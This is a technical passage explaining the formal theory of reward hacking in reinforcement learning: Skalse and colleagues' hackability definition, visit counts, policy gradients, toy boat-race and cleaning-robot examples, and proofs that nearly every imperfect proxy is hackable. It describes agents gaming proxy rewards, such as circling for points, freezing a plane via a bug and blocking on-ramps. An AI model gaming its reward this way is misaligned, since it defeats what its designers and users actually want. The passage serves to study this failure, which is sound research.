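# Reward hackability theorems and the policies that training can reach

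## Proxy rewards, policies and how a reward changes a network

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Reward hacking is a failure in which the program raises that score but does worse by the standard its designers cared about. Engineers had been collecting examples for years before Skalse, Howe and colleagues published what they present as the first formal definition, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a training score hackable if some change of behaviour would raise it while lowering the score the designers meant, and they proved that under broad conditions almost every imperfect score is hackable. It is less clear how much this tells us about a particular trained system, because the theorem covers every behaviour the system could have and training passes through only some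 of them.

### Policies, return and visit counts

The usual model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, describe it as a loop between an agent (the learner) and an environment (everything else). At each time step the agent is in some state and takes an action. It then receives a reward, which is a single number, and finds itself in a new state. A finite Markov decision process consists of:

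- a finite set of states $S$ and a finite set of actions $A$;
- a transition function $T$, which gives the probability of each next state once the current state and action are fixed;
- a distribution $I$ over starting states;
- a reward function $R(s,a)$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, which shrinks rewards that arrive later.

"Markov" means that the current state already contains everything about the past that bears on the future.

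A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. A neural network can play this part: the state goes in and a list of probabilities comes out. The return of a policy is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of the same reward now.

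Written this way, return depends on whole histories, and histories are awkward to compare. Visit counts remove them. The visit count $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. To bring it in, take the expected reward at time $t$, which is the sum over all states and actions of $R(s,a)$ times the probability that the agent is in $s$ and takes $a$ at that moment. Multiply by $\gamma^t$, add over all times, and swap the order of the two sums. Since $R(s,a)$ is the same at every time step, it comes out in front, and what remains behind it is the visit count:

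$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^\pi(s,a).$$

So return is linear in visit counts. It is the sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards. Skalse and colleagues identify this linearity as the key insight behind their results.

A lemma in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) establishes that the visit counts add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ for every policy. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the total is 100, and more visits in one place mean fewer elsewhere. Dividing the counts by this total turns them into probabilities. Much of the literature works with tables of these probabilities, called "occupancy measures"; *Correlated Proxies* (2024), for example, rewrites return as the average reward of state-action pairs drawn from one. Only some tables of counts are possible, because an agent in a given state must either have started there or arrived from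 the state it visited one step before. These conditions are linear equations, and *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the tables satisfying them form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions. Every policy corresponds to a point in this polytope, and a reward function determines the direction in which return increases.

A policy's return is linear in its visit counts but, when there is more than one state, not in its action probabilities. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a hallway in which an agent can step left or right. If the agent tosses a coin once and then walks left forever or right forever, its visit counts and return are the averages of those of the always-left and always-right policies. Averaging the action probabilities instead gives an agent that tosses a new coin at every step. This agent moves back and forth around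 the middle, so its visit counts are quite different and its return need not be close to the average.

### The reward designers mean and the reward they use

The true reward is the reward function that expresses what the designer wants, and the proxy reward is the one used in training. Designers use proxies because the true reward is often hard to write down or measure. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives a widely cited example.

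In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, most players take the goal to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers trained an agent on these points, assuming they would track the informal goal. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, hitting each one just as it reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

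Made-up numbers can illustrate this in terms of visit counts. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99 and each target is worth one point. The circling boat hits a target on every tenth step forever, while the racing boat hits eight targets at the same pace and crosses the line one step after the last. The discounted count of target hits is about 9.5 for the circling boat and 5.2 for the racing boat, so circling scores higher under the proxy. If the true reward is one point for crossing the line, the racing boat gets about 0.44 and the circling boat gets nothing. Both calculations use the same visit counts for each boat but weight them differently.

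DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, which rewards intermediate steps to make the final objective easier to learn. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, reviews the known safe form of shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. When these additions are discounted and summed along a history, every term cancels except $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state, so the agent's actions can't change it. A boat that went in circles would lose on each lap whatever it had gained from shaping. The game's targets lack this property, since a second hit earns as many points as the first.

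The shaping result also shows that a proxy can differ from the true reward in almost every entry and still rank all policies in the same order. The number of wrong entries is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a proxy is. Sutton and Barto warn about the opposite case, in which a plausible proxy ranks policies in the wrong order. For example, a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take them and lose the game.

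### How a reward changes a policy

None of this yet involves learning. The definitions compare finished policies, and a network has to get from one policy to another by changing its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, here written $\theta$. A common family of methods, policy gradients, does this by letting the network act, seeing how much reward followed, and adjusting the parameters so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The simplest member of the family is REINFORCE. For an action $a$ taken in state $s$, its update is in essence

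$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(G - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Here $G$ is the discounted reward that the agent collected from that point on, $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward so far, and $\eta$ is a small positive step size. The last factor, the gradient of the log-probability, points in the direction in parameter space that most quickly makes the sampled action more likely. The update moves the parameters in that direction if $G$ is above $b$, and in the opposite direction, making the action less likely, if $G$ is below $b$. The size of the move is proportional to the difference between $G$ and $b$.

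The baseline does not change the average direction of the update. Action probabilities always add up to one, so a small change of parameters that raises some must lower others by the same total amount. These changes sum to zero, and multiplying them all by a constant baseline still gives a sum of zero. The baseline does change how noisy the updates are. Sutton and Barto ran a simple version of the method on a ten-action problem whose rewards were all around 4, and learning was markedly worse without a baseline because nearly every action looked like a success when the agent tried it.

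*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the same update is used to train language models. The reward is usually a second model's score for the text, minus a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy, typically the model before this stage of training.

In every version, the reward scales an update based on what the agent has just done. The network need not receive the reward function as an input, and the update does not compare the current policy with policies the agent has not tried. Murphy therefore describes these methods as learning a locally optimal policy, meaning one that small parameter changes would not improve. Such a policy may be far from the best one overall.

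Sutton and Barto treat a reward as a specification of what the designer wants, calling it "your way of communicating to the robot what you want it to achieve". The Alignment Forum essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues for reading it as a schedule of reinforcement, a long series of small updates that build some habits into the network and leave others alone.

### Finish, idle, exploit

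The boat game has far too many states to work through by hand, but a toy version with one state and three actions keeps the same conflict. The agent can finish the race, idle, or circle to exploit the scoring system, and then the episode ends.

| Action | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| finish | 1 | 1 |
| idle | 0 | 0 |
| exploit | −1 | 2 |

With a single state and a single choice, the visit count of an action is just its probability, and the hallway problem disappears. A policy is three non-negative numbers that add up to one, and the two returns are

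$$J = p(\text{finish}) - p(\text{exploit}), \qquad J_{\text{proxy}} = p(\text{finish}) + 2\,p(\text{exploit}).$$

(If the agent faced the same choice forever, both returns would grow by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ and comparisons between policies would not change.) Here are a few policies and their returns.

| Policy | $J$ | $J_{\text{proxy}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| always finish | 1 | 1 |
| always idle | 0 | 0 |
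| always exploit | −1 | 2 |
| each action one third of the time | 0 | 1 |
| idle half the time, exploit half the time | −0.5 | 1 |

The proxy agrees exactly with the true reward as long as the policy only finishes or idles. Moving one percentage point of probability from idle to finish raises both returns by 0.01. Moving a point from finish to exploit raises the proxy return by 0.01 but lowers the true return by 0.02. Three policies in the table have a proxy return of 1, but their true returns range from 1 to −0.5.

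Suppose a policy trained on the proxy holds a numerical preference for each action and converts these preferences into probabilities with the softmax rule, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the preference. The three preferences start equal, the baseline is the average proxy reward, 1, and the step size is 0.1. If the first action sampled is exploit, which has a proxy reward of 2, the update raises the preference for exploit by 0.067 and lowers the other two by 0.033 each. The probability of exploiting rises from 0.333 to 0.356, while the probabilities of finishing and idling each fall to 0.322. This single step raises the proxy return from 1 to about 1.034 and lowers the true return from 0 to about −0.034.

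That outcome depended on the starting point. The average push on an action's preference equals the action's probability times its reward minus the policy's average reward, so with equal probabilities, exploit gets a push of one third, finish gets zero, and idle gets minus one third. If the policy instead starts out finishing and idling about half the time each and exploits once in a million tries, the push on finish is about 0.25 and the push on exploit is about 0.0000015, even though exploit has twice the reward. If the probability of exploiting stays near that level, a training run of 10,000 samples has roughly a 1 percent chance of including the action at least once. In the other 99 percent of runs, the agent learns to finish the race, and both returns increase.

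The proxy was the same in both cases, and equally hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition. They assume nothing about the path that optimisation takes through the space of policies, because they consider deep reinforcement learning too poorly understood and too erratic for such assumptions to be safe. They also acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". This leaves open whether it matters that a reward could be gamed by policies that training may never produce.

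## What it means for a proxy reward to be hackable

Skalse and colleagues define hackability by comparing policies two at a time. Two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ are hackable, relative to an environment and a policy set $\Pi$, if $\Pi$ contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the returns under $R_1$ and $R_2$. If $\Pi$ contains no such pair, the two rewards are unhackable. Take $R_1$ to be the true reward and $R_2$ the proxy. Switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ then raises the training score and makes the outcome worse. In the toy boat race, always exploiting and always finishing are such a pair.

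Both inequalities are strict, so ties do not count. A policy change that raises the proxy return but leaves the true return unchanged does not make the pair hackable.

### Two rewards, an environment and a policy set

Whether a proxy reward is hackable depends on the true reward it is paired with, the environment and the policy set. Changing any of these can change whether the proxy is hackable. The dependence on the true reward is the easiest to see. For example, points for hitting targets are a bad proxy for winning a boat race, but they would be a perfect proxy if the only goal were to hit the targets.

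The environment is everything in the Markov decision process except the reward, so it includes the discount factor. Suppose an agent makes a single choice, between a small prize now and a large prize one step later. The true reward is 0 for the small prize and 1 for the large one, and the proxy reward is 1 for the small prize and 3 for the large one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the large prize has a proxy return of 2.7, so it has the higher return under both rewards. With $\gamma = 0.3$, its proxy return is only 0.9, so the small prize has the higher proxy return while the large prize still has the higher true return. Changing only the discount factor has turned an unhackable pair of rewards into a hackable one.

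Changing the transition probabilities can also change which of two policies is better. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a parallel definition that keeps the reward fixed and calls two transition models "exploitable" if they put some pair of policies in opposite orders. The practical worry is an agent that trains in an inaccurate simulator and then acts in the real world.

The results that follow depend mostly on the policy set. The toy boat's two rewards are unhackable as long as it can only finish, idle or mix the two, and hackable once it can exploit. Removing policies can only remove bad pairs of policies, so rewards that are unhackable on one set are unhackable on all of its subsets, and every pair of rewards is unhackable on a set with a single policy. A corollary in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) concludes that a proxy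 is not hackable relative to a set of just two policies, the proxy's optimal policy and the reference policy. This means that moving from the reference policy to the proxy's optimum, which has a higher proxy return, does not lower the true return. The corollary does not rule out a lower true return for the policies that training passes through on the way.

### Equivalent, trivial and simplified rewards

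Two rewards are equivalent on a policy set if they rank its policies in the same order, including ties. Equivalent rewards are unhackable because they never disagree. A reward is trivial on a policy set if it gives every policy in the set the same return. A trivial reward is unhackable with any other reward because it never ranks one policy strictly above another. Skalse and colleagues find both cases fairly uninteresting, and their central question is whether other unhackable pairs exist.

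Unhackability is symmetric, because exchanging $\pi$ and $\pi'$ in the definition has the same effect as exchanging the two rewards. It is not transitive. Any reward $R$ is unhackable with a constant reward, and the constant reward is unhackable with $-R$, but $R$ and $-R$ rank every pair of policies in opposite orders unless the two tie. A designer could therefore start with $R$, replace the reward twice, each time with one that is unhackable with the one before it, and end up with $-R$.

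One might hope that a proxy can be imperfect merely by being simpler than the true reward. The formal version of this idea is simplification. $R_2$ is a simplification of $R_1$ on a policy set if:

- whenever $J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi')$, also $J_2(\pi) \le J_2(\pi')$;
- whenever $J_1(\pi) = J_1(\pi')$, also $J_2(\pi) = J_2(\pi')$;
- at least one pair of policies has different returns under $R_1$ and equal returns under $R_2$.

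A simplification of a reward can create ties between policies that the reward ranks differently, but it cannot reverse their order or break existing ties. It is always unhackable with the reward it simplifies. Simplification has a direction, whereas unhackability is symmetric. A constant reward is a simplification of every non-trivial reward, though a useless one. Two simplifications of the same reward are also unhackable with each other, but two rewards that share a simplification may be hackable. For example, if $R$ is non-trivial, $R$ and $-R$ are hackable because they rank policies in opposite orders, yet the constant reward simplifies both.

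Skalse and colleagues compare simplification with quantilization, which picks a policy at random from the best few percent. Quantilization in effect treats these policies as equally good, while a simplification may also tie policies lower in the ranking.

### The cleaning robot

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A reward is a list of three numbers, one per room in that order, and the robot's return is the sum of the numbers for the rooms it cleans. A deterministic policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, so there are eight.

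| Rooms cleaned | [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 0] | [1, 0, 0] | [1, 1.5, 2] | [1, 1.5, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| attic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| attic, bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| attic, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| bedroom, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| all three | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

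Suppose the owner cares about all rooms equally, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1], but asks the robot to clean only the attic and the bedroom, so the proxy is [1, 1, 0]. These two rewards are unhackable over the eight policies. A policy with a higher true return cleans more rooms. The proxy return is at most 1 for one room, 1 or 2 for two rooms, and 2 for all three, so a policy that cleans more rooms never has a lower proxy return.

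The proxy [1, 1, 0] is not a simplification of the true reward [1, 1, 1] in the formal sense, because cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen tie under the true reward but not under the proxy. The true reward is not a simplification of the proxy either, because cleaning the attic and bedroom ties with cleaning everything under the proxy but not under the true reward. So the two rewards are unhackable even though they are not equivalent, neither is trivial, and neither simplifies the other.

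If the owner asks only for the attic, the proxy becomes [1, 0, 0]. Cleaning only the attic then scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen under the proxy (1 versus 0), but lower under the true reward (1 versus 2). This is the only reversal among the 28 possible pairs of policies, but a single reversal makes the rewards hackable.

A designer can also include every room in the proxy but give them all the same value. Suppose the proxy is [1, 1, 1] and the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2] for the attic, bedroom and kitchen. When the policies are listed in order of increasing true return, their proxy returns are 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, which never decrease. No two policies have the same true return, so there are no ties to preserve, and this proxy is a simplification. It would not be one if the kitchen's true value were 3 instead of 2. Cleaning only the kitchen would then have a higher true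 return than cleaning the attic and bedroom, 3 against 2.5, but a lower proxy return, 1 against 2.

The threshold is a kitchen value of 2.5. At that value, the two policies tie under the true reward, so the rewards are still unhackable. But the proxy is no longer a simplification, because it ranks one of these policies above the other.

From the example, Skalse and colleagues draw the intuition that a designer can leave out details if the omitted details together matter less than any one detail that stays in. They also prove an exact condition for any number of rooms, which amounts to checking that the true and proxy rewards never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders. They see no obvious way to turn this condition into simple rules about what a designer may omit.

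A designer can't change how a reward function compares two policies without affecting other comparisons. Suppose the owner stops caring about the attic, but only when the other two rooms are clean. Giving the same return for cleaning all three rooms as for cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen forces the attic's reward to zero. Every other pair of policies that differ only in the attic then has equal returns too. Skalse and colleagues picture the eight policies as the corners of a cube, which this change flattens into a square.

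These results all assume that the robot never randomises. Suppose it could toss a coin, cleaning the attic on heads and nothing on tails. Under the proxy [1, 1, 0], this policy has a return of 0.5, which is higher than the return of 0 for cleaning only the kitchen. Under the true reward [1, 1, 1], its return is still 0.5, but cleaning only the kitchen now has a return of 1. This pair of rewards is therefore hackable when randomised policies are included, although it was unhackable over the eight deterministic policies.

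The simplification is also hackable once the robot can clean a room only some of the time. A robot that always cleans the attic, and cleans the bedroom half the time, has a return of 1.5 under [1, 1, 1] and 1.75 under [1, 1.5, 2]. A robot that cleans only the kitchen has returns of 1 and 2, so the two reward functions rank these policies in opposite orders. The next section proves that almost every proxy is hackable once policies can vary freely, so neither failure is peculiar to the numbers in this example.

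### Why the definition leaves out the path of training

Skalse and colleagues start from the practical question of when it is safe to optimise a proxy and replace it with the easier question of when optimising a proxy *could* make behaviour worse. They define optimising as any search that produces a sequence of policies and tends towards higher proxy return, whether or not it ever reaches an optimum. If the search may take any path, an improvement on the proxy could do harm exactly when the set of policies contains at least one reversed pair, because the search could step from one member of the pair to the other.

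They allow any path because deep reinforcement learning is unpredictable, as mentioned earlier, and often falls short of the best policy. One therefore cannot assume that training will find the proxy's optimum, or that it will stay near the mediocre policies it has found so far. They cite an experiment with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that researchers had studied for years, in which a new cartwheeling behaviour beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. Someone who had judged a proxy safe by watching the older policies would have had no warning of this behaviour.

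Unhackability is a strong guarantee because no algorithm, however erratic, can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes this kind of safety as ordinal rather than cardinal, because it concerns the order of policies and not the size of errors, and global rather than local, because it covers the entire policy set. A finding of hackability carries little information, since it means only that at least one switch between policies in the set would raise the proxy return and lower the true return.

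### Episodes, bad optima and numerical errors

"Reward hacking" ordinarily refers to an event. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses the term for cases where an agent discovers an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) builds environments around hacks that the designer defines in advance, so a program can check whether an agent used one. Neither approach requires comparing the returns of two policies.

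*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) shows how much the outcome of training can differ from what a proxy's hackability might suggest. The researchers trained agents on nine faulty proxies in four simulated environments, mostly varying the size of the network. The true reward dropped in five of the nine cases. One of the cases without a drop was Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane along a river. The true reward was the game score, while the proxy rewarded surviving longer and shooting less. Larger networks generally flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so both rewards rose.

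Some agents, however, found a bug that holds the plane at the start of the level while the simulation keeps running. This earns a high proxy reward even though the plane makes no progress. A plane that shoots its way past a few checkpoints and then crashes would get a lower proxy reward but a higher score. The proxy was therefore hackable for every agent in the experiment, although only some of them hacked it.

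Behavior can also look like reward hacking when the rewards are unhackable. The deterministic robot from the earlier example, with the proxy [1, 1, 0] and the true reward [1, 1, 1], cleans the attic and the bedroom, gets the highest possible proxy score, and leaves the kitchen dirty. Its owner could fairly say that it had found an unintended way to get full marks. But the rewards are unhackable because no increase in the robot's proxy score can make the house dirtier.

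Other researchers care mainly about the policy that optimisation ends with. *Correlated Proxies* calls a proxy hackable if an optimal policy for it has a lower true return than some base policy, such as ordinary human driving in a traffic simulation. When average speed was the proxy for short commutes, the optimised cars blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely. That proxy is hackable under both definitions.

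A proxy can be hackable even when its optimal policy is also optimal under the true reward. Suppose a cleaning robot's true rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are [1, 1.5, 3], and its proxy rewards are [1, 1, 1]. Cleaning all three rooms is optimal under both, but the pair is hackable because switching from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning the attic and bedroom raises the proxy reward from 1 to 2 and lowers the true reward from 3 to 2.5. A constant proxy is unhackable with respect to any true reward, yet every policy in the set is optimal under it, including the worst.

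The two definitions also differ on a proxy that is the exact negative of the true reward. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, it is about as hackable as a reward can be. *Correlated Proxies* argues that optimising it is not really reward hacking, because nobody would have taken it for a proxy, so its definition covers only proxies that correlate positively with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. This second definition seems closer to how people use the term "reward hacking", but it makes what counts as reward hacking depend on the choice of base policy.

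*Correlated Proxies* also objects that Skalse and colleagues' standard is far too restrictive, because only a multiple of the true reward could meet it. This is a slight overstatement. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), two rewards order all policies alike exactly when they differ by some combination of three changes: multiplication by a positive number, the safe form of shaping described earlier, and moving reward between an action's possible next states without changing the action's average reward. A proxy that differs from the true reward in all three ways may look nothing like it.

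How closely a proxy matches the true reward numerically is therefore a poor guide to whether it is hackable. The shaping function can introduce arbitrarily large errors into individual rewards without changing how policies are ranked.

Small errors can make a proxy hackable by reversing the order of two options. If two actions have true rewards of 1.00 and 0.99 and the proxy swaps these values, each entry is off by only 0.01, but the rewards are hackable. The harm in that case is small, but *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs one in which a slight error does serious damage. Its agent can visit a terminal goal, which is what the designer wants, or an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards it. The terminal goal has a large reward $M$, but after visiting it the agent must spend a very long time in a third state before it can earn anything again. If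 the proxy assigns the instrumental goal even a twentieth of $M$, the agent earns more proxy reward per step by staying there forever, so it never reaches the terminal goal.

### What the authors concede

Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" and say the main problem is its symmetry. Their example is an agent that learns to wash dishes. A large enough policy set contains a policy that solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty. Compared with ordinary dishwashing, this policy has a lower proxy return and, on any sensible view of what people want, a much higher true return, so the two rewards are hackable. But there is no need to worry that training on dishes will steer an agent away from solving climate change, because the agent would not have learned to do that anyway.

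"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" argues that some policies with a low proxy return and a high true return still matter. If such a policy is simple, the agent may find it early in training and behave well, and the designers may start to trust the proxy. Further optimisation then leads the agent away from the good behaviour. The cleaning robot that starts with the kitchen and later switches to the attic and bedroom is a small example of this.

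Restricting the definition to sequences of policies along which the proxy return rises does not break the symmetry. Any reversed pair, ordered by increasing proxy return, is already a two-policy sequence of this kind, so the restricted definition is equivalent to the original. The results are also limited to finite Markov decision processes and to rewards that depend only on the current step, not on the longer history.

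Since a hackable reward need not lead to hacking, Skalse and colleagues call for extensive experiments to learn what makes hacking likely or severe. They also suggest softer versions of the definition. One would ignore reversals in which the true returns differ by less than some threshold, an approach discussed in the section on tolerating reward error. Another would weight each reversal by the chance that training will encounter it. This would deal with the dishwashing example directly, but it requires assumptions about which policies training is likely to visit, and the original definition was designed to avoid such assumptions.

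## Why almost every proxy is hackable once policies can vary freely

Both of the cleaning robot's good proxies failed once the robot could clean a room only some of the time. Skalse and colleagues proved that nearly every proxy fails in the same way, in any finite environment. Their Theorem 1 applies to any policy set that contains an open set, which is a collection where every policy can change slightly in any direction without leaving the collection. Any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on such a policy set are equivalent on it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* restates the theorem to say that, on such a set, any two non-trivial rewards are hackable unless they are equivalent.

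*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on measuring how far apart two rewards are, states the result correctly: if two rewards are unhackable on the set of all policies, either they order the policies identically or at least one of them gives every policy the same return. The abstract of the original paper has a shorter version that is not quite right, that "two reward functions can only be unhackable if one of them is constant". A reward and its double are unhackable because they rank all policies alike, and neither has to be constant. The word "constant" is also too narrow, because a reward that gives $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ on every move can vary from state to state and still give every policy the same return.

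### Crossing level lines

The toy boat race shows why the theorem is true. Its three actions are finish, idle and exploit, with true rewards 1, 0 and −1 and proxy rewards 1, 0 and 2. If we write a policy as three probabilities in that order, the policies fill a triangle with one action at each corner. Each point inside the triangle lies on a line of policies with the same true return and on another line of policies with the same proxy return. The two lines are not parallel, so they cross at that point.

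The policy (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) has a true return of 0.4 and a proxy return of 0.7. Moving 0.1 of probability from idle to exploit gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which raises the proxy return to 0.9 and lowers the true return to 0.3.

The two level lines cut the area around the starting policy into four wedges. Both returns rise in one wedge and fall in the opposite one. In the other two, one return rises while the other falls, and the move from idle to exploit lies in one of these. If we draw the triangle with equal sides, the directions in which the true and proxy returns rise fastest are 120 degrees apart. A third of all small changes to the policy then raise the proxy return and lower the true return, a third do the reverse, and a third move both returns the same way. These proportions are the same everywhere inside the triangle because both returns are linear. Hackability requires only one reversed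 pair, but here every interior policy has a neighbour with a higher proxy return and a lower true return.

A proxy can be hackable even if it only blurs the true reward. Skalse and colleagues consider a true reward shaped like a smooth hump over a row of states, with a proxy that is high on one stretch of the row and low elsewhere. As a made-up example, suppose three places A, B and C have true rewards of 10, 4 and 0, and a pass/fail proxy gives them 1, 1 and 0. The proxy never ranks two places in the wrong order. But an agent that goes to A or C with equal probability has an average true reward of 5 and an average proxy reward of 0.5, while an agent that stays at B gets 4 and 1. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If an agent can randomize between outcomes, the proxy has to preserve the relative sizes of the differences between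 true rewards, not just their order.

### A short proof for agents with memory

The theorem has an easy proof if policies may depend on the agent's whole history. Take two rewards that are non-trivial and unhackable on this larger set of policies. Some policy must be best under both. To find one, collect the policies with the highest return under the first reward and pick one of them with the highest return under the second. Any policy that did better under the second reward would do worse under the first, so the two policies would be a reversed pair. By the same reasoning, some policy is worst under both.

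Suppose the agent tosses a biased coin at the start, then follows the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst policy otherwise. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, both returns rise linearly from their minimum to their maximum. For any other policy $\pi$, this mixture therefore matches $\pi$'s return under the first reward at exactly one value of $\lambda$, say $\alpha$, and under the second at exactly one value, say $\beta$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were different, the mixture with $\lambda$ halfway between them would do better than $\pi$ under one reward and worse under the other. Since the rewards are unhackable, $\alpha$ must equal $\beta$. Both rewards then place every policy at the same fraction of the way from worst to best, so they rank all policies alike.

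The proof also gives a method for finding reversals. For example, the cleaning robot has true reward [1, 1, 1] and proxy [1, 1, 0], which ignores the kitchen. Under both rewards, cleaning all three rooms is best and cleaning nothing is worst. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 1/3 of the maximum return under the true reward and 0 under the proxy, and the midpoint of those fractions gives $\lambda = 1/6$. A robot that cleans everything with probability 1/6, and otherwise cleans nothing, has a true return of 0.5 and a proxy return of 0.33. Cleaning only the kitchen has returns of 1 and 0, so it is better than the mixture under the true reward and worse under the proxy.

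An ordinary policy looks only at the current state, so it can't remember the coin toss. Averaging the action probabilities doesn't help either, as the hallway example showed, so Skalse and colleagues say the short proof does not apply to ordinary policies. But ordinary policies are less limited than this suggests. If the hallway agent starts in the middle square, it could toss the coin only there, always go left from the squares to the left, and always go right from the squares to the right. This rule needs no memory, but it produces exactly the same visit counts as tossing once and remembering the result.

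The same trick works in any finite environment. The possible visit counts form a convex polytope, so the average of two policies' counts is also possible. Dividing the averaged count for each action by the total for its state gives an ordinary policy with those counts. This repairs the short proof for the set of all ordinary policies. The proof still fails for many smaller sets, because the policy with the averaged counts may lie outside the set. For instance, averaging the counts of two deterministic policies usually gives a policy that is far from deterministic.

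### The proof for ordinary policies

The full proof only requires the policy set to contain a small open patch, so the rest of the set can have any shape. The action probabilities in each state add up to one, which leaves $|A| - 1$ of them free. A policy therefore has $|S|(|A|-1)$ free numbers, which comes to two in the boat race. Inside an open patch, each of these numbers can move slightly up or down, so every policy there must take every action with positive probability.

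The proof first shows that a patch of policies corresponds to a patch of visit counts with no directions missing. Write $w(s)$ for the total discounted number of visits to state $s$. Then

$$F^\pi(s,a) = w(s)\,\pi(a \mid s), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{F^\pi(s,a)}{w(s)}.$$

We can divide by $w(s)$ because it is positive when every state is reachable and the agent takes each action with positive probability, as is the case here. Since the counts determine the policy, two different policies in the patch have different counts.

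The counts also have the same number of free dimensions as the policies. There are $|S||A|$ counts, and the linear equations described earlier, one for each state, leave $|S|(|A|-1)$ of them free. By invariance of domain, a theorem of topology, a continuous one-to-one map between spaces of equal dimension sends open sets to open sets. The map from action probabilities to visit counts can therefore bend the patch but cannot reduce its dimension.

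The wedge argument starts from the fact that both returns are linear in the visit counts, so the points with a given return form a hyperplane, a flat slice with one dimension fewer than the space around it. In the boat race, the hyperplanes are the level lines. Any policy inside the patch has two hyperplanes through its visit counts, one for each reward. If the hyperplanes are different, they cross, and in some direction the first return falls while the second rises. A short enough step in that direction stays inside the patch, so it ends at the visit counts of an actual policy, and that policy forms a reversed pair with the original one.

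Two unhackable rewards must therefore share the same hyperplane. They must also increase towards the same side of it, or any step across it would raise one return and lower the other. Two linear functions that meet both conditions can differ only by a positive factor $c$ and a constant $d$:

$$J_2 = c\,J_1 + d.$$

So far this holds only inside the patch, but linearity extends it to the whole policy set. We can shrink the visit counts of any two policies in the set towards a point in the patch until both are inside it. If this takes a tenfold shrinking, the difference in their returns becomes ten times smaller under each reward but keeps its sign. Each reward therefore ranks the pair inside the patch the same way as the original pair.

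In the boat race, we can move the policies "always finish" and "always exploit" nine-tenths of the way towards (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), which gives (0.55, 0.36, 0.09) and (0.45, 0.36, 0.19). Their true returns are 0.46 and 0.26, and their proxy returns are 0.73 and 0.83. The gaps shrink from 2 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.1, but the two rewards still rank the policies in opposite orders. If two rewards never disagree inside the patch, they never disagree anywhere in the set, and the theorem follows.

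*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the theorem differently, by comparing the gradients of the two returns. This proof does not rely on linearity in the reward, so it also covers errors in an agent's model of the environment.

### Restrictions that don't help

Any policy set with some volume contains an open patch. The set of all policies contains an open patch because it includes every policy close to the policy that gives all actions equal probability. Many smaller sets do too, including some that a designer might have expected to be safe.

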